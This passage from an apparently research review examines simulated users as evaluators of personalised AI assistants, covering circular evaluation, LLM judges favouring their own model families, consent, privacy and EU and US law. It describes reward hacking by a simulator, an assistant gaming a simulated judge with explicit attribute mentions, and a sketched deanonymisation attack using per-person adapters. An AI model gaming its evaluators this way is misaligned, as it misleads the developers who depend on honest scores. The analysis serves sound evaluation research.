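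More simulated tests wouldn't solve the problem. Reliably distinguishing a true win rate of 51% from 50% takes about 20,000 independent comparisons, around ten times as many as PRISM-X had. Simulations could supply them cheaply, but with that many, even a slight bias towards longer answers could produce a highly statistically significant result.

The case for using simulated users in training is stronger, as long as real people judge the finished assistant. Suh and colleagues showed that training with a simulator fine-tuned on real messages can improve an assistant's general conversation, and Singh and colleagues showed that even invented preferences can be useful training material. In both studies, real people gave the final verdict, so the result could be valid even if the simulated users were wrong about individuals. A developer who tests the assistant only on the simulator that trained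 it lacks this protection, as the rise from 68.5 to 88.5 shows.

None of these comparisons supports using a simulation as the only judge of whether an assistant suits one person. The prompted personas in PRISM-X hardly improved on the popular ranking, and the other studies either averaged over users or used simulators that didn't represent specific people. No study has tested whether fine-tuning on one person's messages would do better.

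The PRISM-X data could be used for an inexpensive first test. Kirk and colleagues released the human and simulated results together, so another team could have a new simulation rank the assistants from the same transcripts. The simulation would need to clearly beat a τ of 0.18 and do worse when given another participant's data. Each participant sent fewer than 50 messages in total, about three to each assistant per round, which is too few to train a separate adapter for each person. It would be more practical to give a shared simulator the participant's ratings from three earlier rounds as examples and test it on the fourth.

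## How circular evaluation arises and how to guard against it

An assistant and a simulated user may agree because both are right about the person or because both make the same mistake. An evaluation is circular to the extent that its score reflects data, models or assumptions that the assistant, the simulation and the judge share. The score can then be high even if what they share misrepresents the person.

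Ruth's simulation made the same choice as Ruth in 66 of 100 pairs. If an assistant matches the simulation in 80 of those pairs, and its mismatches fall at random, it will match Ruth in about 60. A second assistant that also matches the simulation in 80 pairs, but repeats all 34 of the simulation's mistakes, will match Ruth in only 46, which is worse than tossing a coin. Yet both assistants get the same score when tested against the simulation.

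The assistant is supposed to learn about Ruth from her simulation, so some sharing between the two is harmless. It becomes a problem when they agree about something that didn't come from Ruth.

### Misreading the same conversations

A company testing a memory feature might give the assistant a user's chat history and build the simulation from the same history. The assistant could then score well by repeating names and phrases from that history. Two models may also misread the same conversation in the same way.

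*Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026) provides the best evidence on this. A model listed lasting facts and preferences about users, based on either real WildChat conversations or synthetic ones, and three annotators judged whether each item made sense. They doubted or rejected an additional 22% of the items when the conversations were real rather than synthetic. Of all the doubtful items, 54% were overgeneralisations, such as concluding from one translation request that a user "is learning French". Another 16% confused the task with the person, such as concluding from a fictional cover letter that a user had five years of marketing experience.

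If Ruth once asked for a French translation on behalf of a pupil, an assistant might wrongly note that she is learning French. A prompted persona built from the same conversation might make the same mistake and welcome French examples, and the test would count this as successful personalisation. A fine-tuned simulation has no written list of facts to get wrong, but a scoring rubric drawn from the same history could still contain the error.

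Models also agree with each other more than with people about when a fact about the user matters. Zhang and colleagues gave five models and the three annotators 3,969 combinations of a user attribute and a new request, and asked whether the attribute should affect the answer. Each annotator answered yes about 20% of the time, and the models 40 to 60%. In one example, a small model marked a user's creativity as relevant to a factual question about musical modes and scales. Agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect, averaged 0.60 between two models, 0.43 between two people and 0.30 between a model and a person. An assistant, a simulation and a judge from three different companies could therefore easily agree on something most people would reject.

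### Answers that look personal

In their final experiment, Zhang and colleagues tested whether people and models agree on what makes a good personalised answer. The same five models wrote answers using only attributes that most annotators had considered relevant, so that earlier mistakes wouldn't affect the results. The annotators compared each personalised answer with a generic one, without knowing which was which. For each attribute, they rated the pair from 1 (strongly prefer the generic answer) to 5 (strongly prefer the personalised one), for a total of 1,101 ratings across 80 pairs. The five models then judged the answers too.

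| Judge | Average rating (3 is neutral) | Correlation with the average human rating |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 3.18 | |
| Gemma-4-31B | 3.41 | 0.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.43 | 0.36 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 3.49 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.52 | 0.31 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 4.02 | 0.38 |

The annotators rated the personalised answer no better than the generic one in 54.6% of cases, including ties. Their average rating was slightly above neutral, so they didn't dislike personalisation overall. But all five models overstated its benefit. Measured from the neutral point, each model's average preference for the personalised answers was between 2.3 and 5.8 times as large as the annotators'.

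The low correlations partly reflect disagreement among the annotators, whose own ratings correlated at only 0.325 with one another. At that level of agreement, a fourth annotator's ratings would correlate at about 0.44 with the average of the other three, not far above the best models' correlations. The inflated ratings are a more serious problem, because collecting more of them wouldn't bring the average down.

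The annotators had to imagine what a user with each attribute would want. The users themselves might have liked the personalised answers more, or found them intrusive. However, the participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* judged answers to their own questions and didn't favour the ones that used their memories either.

Zhang and colleagues found one likely cause of the inflation. Some models often mention the user's attributes explicitly, with openings such as "Given your interest in machine learning...". The models that did this most often as writers also tended to reward it most as judges. The correlation was 0.90, though with only five models, a correlation at least that strong would arise by chance about 4% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the opposite bias. It mentioned attributes in only 5% of its answers, and as a judge it rated answers that mentioned them 0.39 points lower.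 For the annotators, the difference was only 0.03.

An assistant could therefore score well with a simulated Ruth by writing "As a school librarian, you'll know...". The swap test wouldn't expose this trick, because the remark would score lower with Omar's simulation, and that drop would look like evidence that the assistant had learned something specific to Ruth.

### Judges that favour related models

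A judge may prefer its own model's answers because they are better, so raw win rates can't show bias. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares a judge's scores for its own answers with trusted scores for the same answers. Other researchers keep the answer fixed and change the judge.

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight recent models answer 620 medical questions from doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers without seeing which model wrote them. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven models did. This bias ranged from 0.32 places for the smaller Qwen model to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5's bias of 0.97 places was close to the maximum possible for it, because the other models already ranked its answers about second on average.

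The usual precautions barely helped. The bias was 1.26 places when the judges had no scoring criteria, and revealing the models' names reduced it by only 0.09. The study can't show whose ranking was right because the doctors' review is unfinished. The bias still matters for a test of personalisation, because a model tends to write and judge by the same standard, which may not be the user's.

Judges are also biased towards related models. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested four older open-weight families and never let a judge score its own answers. Each family's judge still supported that family's answers more than the other judges did, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. Adjusting for human judgements of quality didn't reduce the effect. Familiarity may explain much of it, since judges assigned each token in a related model's answer about twice the probability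 they assigned to tokens in other answers. Accounting for this reduced the estimated effect by 61%, although that doesn't prove familiarity was the cause.

Judges can favor their own answers even when the scoring criteria are detailed. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested this in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* with criteria that a program could check, such as whether an answer contained commas. When an answer failed a criterion, some judges were over 50% more likely to pass it if they had written it themselves. On a medical benchmark with more subjective criteria, GPT-5 overrated its own answers by about four points compared with a panel of judges. The bias affected criteria about communication more than those about accuracy, which is worrying for personal rubrics because they are largely about communication.

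*Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude judges favoured their own model families, while Llama and Mistral judges didn't. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) had ten models judge sets of story constraints chosen from a shared list, so that writing style couldn't reveal who had chosen them. Self-preference disappeared when the sets had no labels. Labelling a set as the judge's own raised its score, and labelling it as another's lowered it, whether or not the label was true. Researchers should therefore hide who wrote each reply, although an assistant's replies will still have a recognisable style.

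The relationship between two models can also be hard to see. *Preference Leakage* (2025) found that judges favour models trained on text from the judge itself or from a related model. An assistant from a different company may still have been trained on such text.

These studies tested judges rather than simulated users. A Qwen model trained on Ruth's messages might or might not keep Qwen's preferences among answers, and measuring this would require simulating Ruth with several base models.

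### An audit of PALATE

PALATE, the role-playing benchmark with five simulated volunteers, has several overlapping parts. It is a useful case because Zhu and colleagues document its parts so fully.

| Shared element | Role in building or scoring the test | Role among the 16 systems tested |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Base model for all five simulations | Came 13th |
| GPT family | GPT-5.5 was the main judge | GPT-5.4 came 1st and GPT-5.1 came 3rd |
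| DeepSeek family | V4 Flash played every character in the volunteers' chats | V4 Pro came 4th, V4 Flash 7th and V3.2 8th |
| Volunteers' training conversations | Source of both the simulations and the personal rubrics | None |

The overlap with Qwen did not visibly affect Qwen's rank, which was 13th both overall and on the personal scores alone. The model was 5.7 points ahead of the next system on a 100-point scale, so it could have had an unfair advantage smaller than that without gaining a place.

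GPT-5.4's first place is much less secure. The overall score gives equal weight to personal fit, the quality of single replies and the quality of whole conversations. GPT-5.4 scored 85.06 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 84.82, a difference of less than 0.04 points on the sum of three five-point ratings. Even a slight bias toward a related model could have produced that lead. On personal fit alone, DeepSeek V4 Pro came first and GPT-5.4 second. Zhu and colleagues treat the overall score only as a summary for display.

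To check the judge, they had Claude Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek V4 Pro score a sample of 1,600 replies and conversations again. The resulting rankings had these correlations with GPT-5.5's:

| What was ranked | Claude Opus 4.8 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Personal fit | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Single replies | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| Whole conversations | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| Overall | 0.74 | 0.70 |

This makes it unlikely that the broad ranking for personal fit is a quirk of GPT-5.5, but it doesn't rule out favouritism towards a few systems. With 16 systems, one could move seven places while the rest stayed in the same order, and the correlation would still be 0.92. Both extra judges were also among the systems tested, and Zhu and colleagues report only correlations, so readers can't see how each judge ranked models related to it. The weaker agreement on whole conversations matters most for first place, because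 Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat GPT-5.4 on whole conversations but lost to it on single replies.

The team could run a better check using the same scores, without any new conversations. For each system related to one of the three judges, they could compare that judge's ranking with the other judges' rankings, as Ansari and colleagues did.

The simulations and rubrics, which every judge relies on, are also based on the same conversations. Each simulation learned from them how a volunteer reacts, and the rubrics explain what those reactions mean. If a volunteer types "haha nice" out of habit, the simulation might type it to every system, and the rubric might count it as satisfaction. The volunteers' held-out ratings can reveal an unreliable rubric, but not a simulation that reacts wrongly.

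All the ratings behind the rubrics were also for replies from DeepSeek V4 Flash. They contain no evidence of how a volunteer would feel about a habit this model never showed, so the judge's assessment of that habit in another system is a guess.

### When training exploits the test

Training an assistant against a simulated user can create circularity even if the two started out unrelated, because training reinforces any behaviour that scores well, including behaviour that only the simulated user would reward. Suh and colleagues trained an assistant with a simple prompted user. It gained 20 points with that user, but real people didn't prefer it to the original.

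The same thing can happen when researchers train the simulator. Turing-RL rewards a simulator for passing as a real user. In early experiments, Wang and colleagues found that the judge came to rate the simulator's messages as more human than the real ones. This is reward hacking, where a model raises its score without achieving what the score is meant to measure. They therefore capped the reward. They also penalised messages much longer or shorter than the real one.

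The cap reduces the incentive but doesn't eliminate it. A tie with the real message earns 0.5 and the maximum reward is 0.67, so a message that seems slightly more like the user than her own still earns more than a perfect imitation. Capping the reward at 0.5 would remove this incentive, and giving messages that beat the real one less than 0.5 would discourage them.

Some of the excess remained in the finished model. On chat, people chose its messages over the real ones 57% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had no part in the training, gave one version an average score of 4.26. The training judge and the simulator were both Qwen models, but the result can't be a quirk of that family alone, since people and Claude showed the same tendency. A more likely explanation, from Kang and colleagues, is that judges favour messages typical of the person. The preferences of such a predictable user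 would be unrealistically easy for an assistant to learn.

### LLM judges as the check on realism

Using an LLM judge to check a simulation isn't always circular. In a Turing test, the researcher knows which message is real, so they can measure how often the judge is right. When Wang and colleagues ran this test for 50 users in each of their two datasets, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right at least as often as the majority vote of about six people in most comparisons.

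The check becomes weaker when researchers use it to choose the simulation, because they may select one whose flaws the judge misses. Zhu and colleagues compared several training methods on two volunteers, using two LLM judges. The method they chose, training adapters, fooled GPT-5.5 47% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 55% of the time. Retraining all the weights fooled them 65% and 59% of the time, again more than a perfect imitation should. The researchers didn't choose on score alone, as they preferred adapters partly for being cheaper and less likely to memorise a small dataset.

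A rating without a known right answer is harder to interpret. Zhu and colleagues also had a judge rate how well each message matched the volunteer's voice and habits. The simulations averaged 77.6 out of 100, compared with 61.7 for the best prompted personas. But the paper gives no score for the volunteers' real messages, which could have scored higher or lower than the simulations. A lower score is plausible, since the Turing-RL simulator outscored real users on a similar rating.

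### Four safeguards

| Safeguard | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Separate conversations for the assistant, simulation and rubric | Shared phrases, and the effect of one misread conversation on the whole test | Mistakes that models repeat across conversations |
| Different model families | Much of the preference for a relative's style | Tastes and errors common to most models |
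| Several simulations of each person | Quirks of one base model or training run | Gaps in the person's history |
| A sample judged by the real person | Any shared error that affects the sampled answers | Chance error and the person's own inconsistency |

If the simulation and the rubric are built from separate conversations, each gets only some of Ruth's 200 training conversations. An assistant that starts out knowing nothing about her needs none of them, which is one reason to test it that way. Separating the conversations also can't correct for the fact that she had all of them with the same assistant.

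The assistant, the simulated person and the judge all have to come from **different model families**. In a second experiment by Ansari and colleagues, models played doctors and talked to a patient simulated by a Mistral model, which was unrelated to any of the doctors. The models that played the doctors were still the judges, and they still favoured their own conversations by 0.53 to 0.62 places. The unrelated patient kept one source of bias out of the conversations but couldn't prevent bias in the judging.

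Adding more judges helps less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families, mostly on whether one sentence follows from another. If $k$ judges' errors have an average correlation of $\bar\phi$, the number of independent votes they are worth is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

The average correlation between judges was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.2 independent votes. Even an unlimited number of similar judges would be equivalent to only 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, although nine independent judges would almost never be unanimously wrong. The result was similar, at 2.0 votes, when judges chose the better of two answers. Pombal and colleagues also found that panels reduced self-preference but did not eliminate it.

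Several simulations of one person have the same limit. If the errors of Ruth's simulations were also correlated at 0.39, five of them would give about as much information as two independent ones. The real correlation could be higher, because all five would be based on the same limited writing. A second simulation is still worth building because it can reveal when an assistant has only learned the first one's quirks.

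**The real person's judgements** are the only safeguard that adds new information about her preferences. Suppose the simulation compares the plain assistant's and the note-taker's responses to 1,000 requests, and Ruth judges a random 100 of those pairs without labels. The researcher can compare the note-taker's win rate under the simulation's judgements and under Ruth's on those 100 pairs, then use the difference to correct the simulation's result for all 1,000. This removes the simulation's average bias, even if its source is unknown.

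Unfortunately, a mediocre simulation saves Ruth little work. If her choices and the simulation's have a correlation of $\rho$, the best such correction makes $n$ of her judgements worth at most

$$\frac{n}{1-\rho^2}$$

judgements without a simulation. If both choose the note-taker about half the time and agree on 66% of pairs, $\rho$ is 0.32, and her 100 judgements are worth 111. At 80% agreement, they are worth 156. Kohli cites a related proof by Dorner and colleagues from 2025. When a judge is no more capable than the system it judges, no correction method can reduce the need for trusted judgements by more than half.

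### When an imperfect ranking is good enough

A simulated user can make some mistakes and still rank systems correctly if its errors are random or the systems are far apart. In PALATE, the weakest system scored 54.6 overall and the strongest 85.1, so a slight bias toward related models couldn't have reversed their order.

Circular errors favour particular systems and can easily decide close contests. Awuni and colleagues measured an average family advantage of 6.7 percentage points. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a widely used leaderboard, eight of the nine gaps between neighbouring systems in the top ten were smaller than that. This comparison is rough because the two figures measure different things. In a more direct test, Awuni and colleagues found that 18.5% of outcomes differed between a balanced panel and one in which a judge was related to one of the two candidates.

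Personalisation usually produces close contests, such as the 51% to 49% result between the individually trained and pooled assistants in PRISM-X.

Comparing an assistant's answers with its memory on and off avoids part of the problem, because the same model writes both sets and a judge that favours the model's family should favour them about equally. The bias towards visibly personal answers remains, because only the version with memory can mention that Ruth is a librarian. The judges in Zhang and colleagues' experiment made a similar choice, between answers written with and without user information, and all five overrated the personalised ones. If Ruth has time to judge only a few pairs, she should judge pairs that compare the assistant's answers with memory on and off.

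## Consent and privacy

The best safeguards against circular evaluation require the real person to supply enough conversations for several simulations, judge some of the answers herself, and let other researchers see enough of the material to check the results. Better tests therefore use more of her data and expose it to more people.

### What the person agrees to

Ruth, the invented librarian, consented to being simulated, but her consent has to cover several uses of her data. The researcher will read messages she wrote to get a letter finished, and will train a model that can write new ones in her style. Other teams may want copies of the model. The companies whose assistants are being tested will receive any information about her that appears in the simulation's messages.

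The range of permitted questions is the hardest part to define. Ruth may be happy for a simulation of her to choose between two versions of a letter, but the same model will also answer if somebody asks how she votes or whether she would report a colleague for stealing. It will answer questions that her messages don't address, including ones she has never considered. Its answers may also be wrong. Digital twins often give the typical person's answer, and anyone who takes that answer for Ruth's may come to believe something false about her.

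A consent form can limit the simulation's use, for instance to comparing assistants on office writing for one year. Anyone with their own copy of the adapter can ignore that limit, so it is easier to enforce if the researcher keeps the simulation on a server and lets other teams connect their assistants to it. The researcher can then refuse other uses, keep a record of every conversation and switch the simulation off when the year is over.

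Deletion has to cover the original messages, the adapter, any written profile or scoring rubric, and the transcripts of simulated conversations. An assistant that trained against Ruth's simulation may keep some of what it learned even after all of these are deleted.

### How existing projects handle it

| Project | What the simulations are built from | Who can get the data |
|---|---|---|
| PALATE | About 1,000 rated role-play messages per person | Anyone, including the adapters and rubrics |
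| Twin-2K-500 | 500 survey answers per person | Anyone |
| PRISM-X | Survey profiles and statements of values | Anyone, including the simulated results |
| Park and colleagues' interviews | Two-hour life stories and survey answers | Not public |
| SWE-WhatIf user study | Part of one programming session per person | Nobody, as the researchers deleted it |

*SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) had the strongest protections for participants. The system replays a recorded programming session with a new coding agent and a simulated user, which is a model prompted with what the real user wanted and how they write. Sixteen people supplied their own sessions. The researchers replaced passwords and identifying details on the participants' computers before anything was uploaded, took only the parts they needed, and told participants that the companies running the models would receive those parts. After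 the replays, they deleted the sessions and everything they had built from them.

The participants also watched replays of their simulations and marked 49% of the replies as sounding like them, 38% as partly like them and 13% as not like them. Three people found that their simulation kept insisting on something they would have let go. Few other projects give people this chance to object to a misrepresentation. The replays were also useful to the participants, and 14 of the 16 changed how they ranked the coding agents. Deleting the simulations means that no other team can repeat the test on them.

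By contrast, the paid volunteers for PALATE, the role-playing benchmark, gave informed consent and, Zhu and colleagues report, explicitly authorised public release of their de-identified data and personal adapters. Naming the adapters matters because someone who agrees to share "research data" may not expect that to include a working imitation of them. The release will also include the five personal rubrics, which are more intimate than a typical product survey because people use role-play for companionship and emotional comfort. One volunteer's rubric, for example, rewards "honest vulnerability" and "permission-based tenderness".

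In their ethics statement, Zhu and colleagues set no limits on how others may use the adapters and describe no way to withdraw. A withdrawal could stop new downloads but would not remove copies people already have. The release does let other researchers run the swap test that the original study lacks.

Participants in PRISM-X agreed to take part and to have their answers linked to those they had given two years earlier. Kirk and colleagues don't mention asking them separately about being simulated. This is understandable, because prompting GPT-4o with a survey profile looks like ordinary data analysis. But the simulations also included conversations about the participants' emotional wellbeing, and the released data pairs these invented conversations with the real people's pseudonymous records, so a careless user could confuse the two.

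Twin-2K-500 raises a different problem because the real answers are sensitive by themselves. Toubia and colleagues paid each participant $37 in total, and anyone can download the individual responses, which cover a 22-question depression scale, a 21-question anxiety scale, religion, politics and income. About eleven unrelated yes-or-no answers could single out one of the 2,058 participants. Although this wouldn't reveal a name, a relative who knew that someone had taken part, and knew a few of their answers, might find the rest.

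Park and colleagues' interviews would be even harder to disguise, since they averaged about 6,500 words and covered childhood, family, relationships and experiences of arrest. Participants received $60 for the interview and the first round of surveys and experiments, and consented to academic use only. The first version of the study, from 2024, proposed giving researchers open access to aggregated answers to fixed questions, but requiring approval to ask individual simulations new questions. This restriction is sensible because a simulation reveals more than the answers it was built from only when it is asked new questions.

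### What people accept from a personalised assistant

None of these projects asked a large group how they would feel about being simulated. The nearest evidence is a survey that Kirk and colleagues gave the 530 PRISM-X participants about six ways for an AI model to learn about its user. Participants rated each from 0 to 100 for usefulness, for how much control it left them, and for comfort. These averages follow from the study's regression results:

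| What the model learns from | Usefulness | Control | Comfort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions the user wrote | 77 | 74 | 77 |
| The user's ratings of answers | 74 | 70 | 75 |
| Full chat history | 71 | 58 | 62 |
| Demographics | 64 | 58 | 60 |
| Psychological characteristics | 56 | 47 | 47 |
| Facial expressions and eye movements | 41 | 34 | 32 |

Overall, methods that use explicit judgements (the first two) averaged 74.2, and methods that infer preferences averaged 52.5. The chat history row is the most relevant because a fine-tuned simulation learns from such history. Participants found chat history almost as useful as their own ratings but thought it gave them much less control.

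The survey is only indirect evidence of attitudes to simulation, because its questions were about an assistant that adapts to the participant, who gets better answers in return. A simulation answers in the participant's place, usually for a developer's benefit, and may be given questions nobody has thought of yet. Someone could welcome an assistant that remembers her chats and still object to a model that imitates her. Someone else might find a simulation that runs for one afternoon on a university server less intrusive than an assistant that monitors her every day. The respondents had also chosen to return for a second study of personalisation, so they may be more comfortable with it than most people.

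### What a simulation can reveal

A simulation can still identify people after their names are removed from the training data, most obviously because it may repeat passages it has memorised. In *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models* (2023), Lukas, Salem and colleagues fine-tuned versions of GPT-2 on court cases, health-related reviews and company emails, then recovered names and other identifying details from the models. Training with differential privacy, which adds noise to limit the influence of any one sentence, reduced the leakage, but about 3% of the identifying details still leaked.

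Differential privacy can hide whether a particular sentence was in Ruth's data. But applied to all of her data, it would guarantee that the model came out much the same with or without that data, which would make the model useless as a simulation of her.

Adapters seem to leak less than some other kinds of fine-tuning. In *An Empirical Analysis of Memorization in Fine-tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (2022), Mireshghallah, Uniyal and colleagues found this and showed that training only a model's output layer made it the most vulnerable to attack. Zhu and colleagues used adapters and went through each volunteer's messages only once, which also reduces leakage. But an adapter's small size doesn't itself protect the messages, since it still holds far more numbers than Ruth's 1,000 messages hold words.

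An attacker may also want to know whether a particular text was in the training data. This is called a membership inference attack, and researchers often score it by the chance that it ranks a text from the training set above one from outside it. Guessing scores 0.5. *Membership Inference Attacks against Fine-tuned Large Language Models via Self-prompt Calibration* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that raised the score from about 0.7 to 0.9 on fine-tuned models. All three studies used models trained on many people's text, so their figures can't be applied directly to a simulation of one person.

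An attacker who confirms that a text was in a model's training data learns more when the model was trained on only one person's data. With Ruth's adapter, the attacker learns that the text came from Ruth's conversations, rather than only that it came from one of a million contributors.

The adapter could even help to identify texts it never saw. Given an anonymous post $t$ with $|t|$ tokens, an attacker could compare the probabilities that two people's simulations assign to it:

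$$s(t)=\frac{\log p_{\text{Ruth}}(t)-\log p_{\text{Omar}}(t)}{|t|}$$

A high score means the post reads more like Ruth than like Omar. This is the swap test used as an attack, and the better a simulation does on the test, the better the attack should work. Suppose the attack recognises 90% of Ruth's posts and wrongly flags 1% of other people's. On a forum with 10,000 users, it would flag about 100 innocent people, so a match would be weak evidence that Ruth wrote the post. Among 30 members of staff posting anonymously about their head teacher, it would flag an innocent person less than a third of the time.

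A simulation could also expose traits the person never disclosed. In *Beyond Memorization* (2024), Staab, Vero and colleagues gave language models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked for attributes such as location, income and sex. GPT-4's first guess was right about 85% of the time. Personality seems harder to infer, judging by the earlier experiment with Facebook posts. Anyone who has the person's text can make such inferences without a simulation, but someone who has only the adapter could use it to generate a few hundred messages and analyse those.

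A model prompted with a person's profile can reveal details from that profile without any attack. In Kirk and colleagues' study, simulated participants often repeated phrases from their profiles and disclosed more about their values and experiences than the real participants did (an average of 3.93 against 2.54 on a scale from 1 to 10). When the assistant under test belongs to another company, that company receives those details.

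### Other people's words

Ruth's messages may also contain information about other people. For example, she may have asked the assistant for a letter to a mother whose son has lost three books since his parents separated. Removing the names would keep strangers from identifying the family, but people at the school could still recognize them. Ruth can consent to the use of her own habits and tastes, but she can't consent for the boy or his mother. If she wrote the message at work, the school may also have a say in whether it can be used.

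Consent is a bigger problem with private chats. Gwern's plan to train a model on his own archive would ideally include the comments he was replying to, and could later add emails and messages from the encrypted app Signal. He expects such a model to hold "the most sensitive possible data" and proposes tamper-proof servers with encrypted connections. These would protect him and his correspondents against thieves, but wouldn't give the correspondents any choice about being included. Few people could find everyone who had written to them over ten years to ask for consent.

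If training counts errors only on Ruth's words, the model is less likely to memorise what others wrote to her. It can still learn about them from her replies. For example, "so sorry about the divorce" reveals the news without quoting the person who told her. Training on every speaker's words in the chat logs would also teach the model to imitate her friends.

Zhu and colleagues avoided most of this because their volunteers had talked only to an AI model. Conversations with assistants are therefore a better source than private messages, as long as the researcher removes passages about other people. Kim and colleagues' method of replacing details on the participant's computer is safer than collecting everything and cleaning it later, because the researchers never receive the originals.

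### When a model counts as personal data in Europe

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about anyone who can be identified. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, applied this to AI models in Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024. Under the opinion, a model counts as anonymous only if there is at most an insignificant chance that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set, or obtain it through ordinary questions, by any means reasonably likely to be used. The Board rejected the idea that a model is automatically anonymous because it contains only numbers.

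The Board doesn't regard a model as anonymous if it is designed to provide information about a person in its training data. One of its examples is a model fine-tuned on recordings of someone's voice to imitate it. An adapter trained to write and choose as Ruth does is very similar. The opinion guides regulators and doesn't bind courts, but a researcher in the EU would be unwise not to treat such an adapter as personal data.

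If Ruth's name is removed, it is less clear whether her adapter is personal data. In September 2025, in a case between the European Data Protection Supervisor and the Single Resolution Board, the EU's Court of Justice held that pseudonymised data isn't necessarily personal data for every recipient, because this depends on whether the recipient has realistic means of identifying the person. The researcher who knows which adapter is Ruth's is clearly handling personal data, but a stranger who downloads it might not be, unless memorised passages or a comparison with her public posts would identify her.

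If the GDPR applies, the researcher needs a legal basis. Consent must be specific, informed and freely given, and it is doubtful that Ruth's would be freely given if her employer asked her to take part. An organisation can sometimes rely on its legitimate interests instead, but it must weigh them against the person's interests and reasonable expectations. People who type requests into a chatbot probably don't expect the company to build a model that impersonates them. The GDPR has stricter rules for information about health, religion, politics and sexual orientation, and the EU's Court of Justice has applied them to information that reveals these things only indirectly.

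The mother of the boy with the lost books also has rights. Researchers who get personal data from someone else normally have to inform the people it concerns, unless this would take disproportionate effort, an exception that applies particularly in research. Another exemption, for purely personal or household activities, might cover Ruth if she trained a model on her own messages for private use, but not a company that tests products on that model.

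Ruth can withdraw her consent at any time, and withdrawing must be as easy as giving it. Tests that the researcher has already run remain lawful. If there is no other legal basis for keeping her data, she can demand that the researcher erase it. Research has a limited exception where erasure would seriously impair the work. If an organisation has published the data, it must also take reasonable steps to tell others using it about her request. Erasure is much easier with a separate adapter than with a shared simulator, because the researcher can delete one file without changing the base model. Removing one person from a model trained on thousands of people may require retraining it. The Board's opinion allows for regulators to order the deletion of a model that a developer trained unlawfully.

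Zhu and colleagues work in China, where the Personal Information Protection Law requires separate consent before an organisation makes someone's personal information public. Their explicit authorisation for the adapters fits that requirement.

### Likeness and privacy in the United States

US law has no single equivalent of the GDPR. Most of the recent laws on "digital replicas" concern how people look and sound. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, added voices to the state's protection of names and likenesses. A 2024 California law makes some contracts for digital replicas of performers unenforceable unless they describe the intended uses in reasonably specific terms. It defines a replica as a highly realistic representation of someone's voice or visual likeness. The NO FAKES Act, a federal bill reintroduced in 2025, has a similar definition. A simulation that only writes text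 falls outside both definitions.

The right of publicity, which varies by state, generally restricts the commercial use of a person's name or identity. It could apply if a company advertised that a simulation of a well-known author preferred its assistant. It would protect Ruth much less if the company used her simulation privately and never named her. Copyright protects the wording of her messages but not her style. In its 2024 report on digital replicas, the US Copyright Office recommended a new federal law and advised against extending it to artistic style.

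Privacy law may offer Ruth more, depending on where she lives. California's Consumer Privacy Act gives people a right to have some of their data deleted, and it covers inferences a business draws to profile their preferences. Under a 2024 amendment, personal information can also exist inside an AI system that can output it. But the Act applies mainly to larger businesses, not to universities. Federally funded research on human subjects normally requires informed consent, but some studies of publicly available information are exempt.

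American regulators have also ordered companies to delete models. In a 2021 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, the photo app company Everalbum had to delete face recognition technology it had developed from users' photos. Regulators could likewise order a company to delete an adapter if the company had deceived people about what it would do with their messages.

### Writers whom nobody asked

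Researchers can use public text to simulate people who have never heard of the project. Some are public figures. Daniel Dennett took part in the experiment with his own imitation, but fine-tuning ChatGPT on the complete works of 30 authors required only their books. Others are private people who have posted publicly, such as the Amazon reviewers and Reddit users in the imitation experiments.

Kim and colleagues simulated both the 16 participants in their user study and the developers behind 89 recorded sessions from public collections. Those developers had chosen to publish their sessions, and the licences allow reuse, but that isn't quite the same as agreeing to be impersonated. Kim and colleagues warn that such simulators could be used elsewhere to imitate people without their knowledge or consent, and they did not release any of the simulators.

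There is a reasonable case for studying public writers without their permission. Novelists expect strangers to interpret their books, critics have long analysed and parodied authors, and research would suffer if every author could veto it. The case is weaker for someone who reviewed kitchen scales for other shoppers. It is also weaker for a novelist when the model gives opinions in her name rather than just imitating her prose.

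Simulating a writer without her consent also undermines the test, because only she can provide the choices that would show whether the model has learned her preferences. Without them, researchers can make claims about how well the model imitates her style, but not about whether it has learned what she wants.

### Speaking for a patient

Medical ethicists have thought the most about when a model may stand in for someone, because some patients can no longer be asked. Doctors usually ask a relative what an unconscious patient would have wanted. *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) reviewed 16 studies and found that relatives predicted patients' wishes correctly only 68% of the time. Many relatives also find the responsibility distressing.

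In 2014, Rid and Wendler proposed a "patient preference predictor" that would estimate a patient's wishes from what people with similar characteristics had said they wanted. Critics objected that this would treat the patient as a member of a group. In *Patient Preference Predictors and the Problem of Naked Statistical Evidence* (2018), Sharadin compared it to convicting a defendant on statistics alone, because the prediction might well be right but wouldn't rest on anything about the particular patient.

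Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) answer that objection in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* by proposing to fine-tune a language model on material from the patient, such as writings and earlier treatment decisions. They argue that its predictions could be more accurate for individuals than the group-based version's, and would reflect the patient's own values and reasons. They see it as an unfinished tool that could address the main worries about autonomy.

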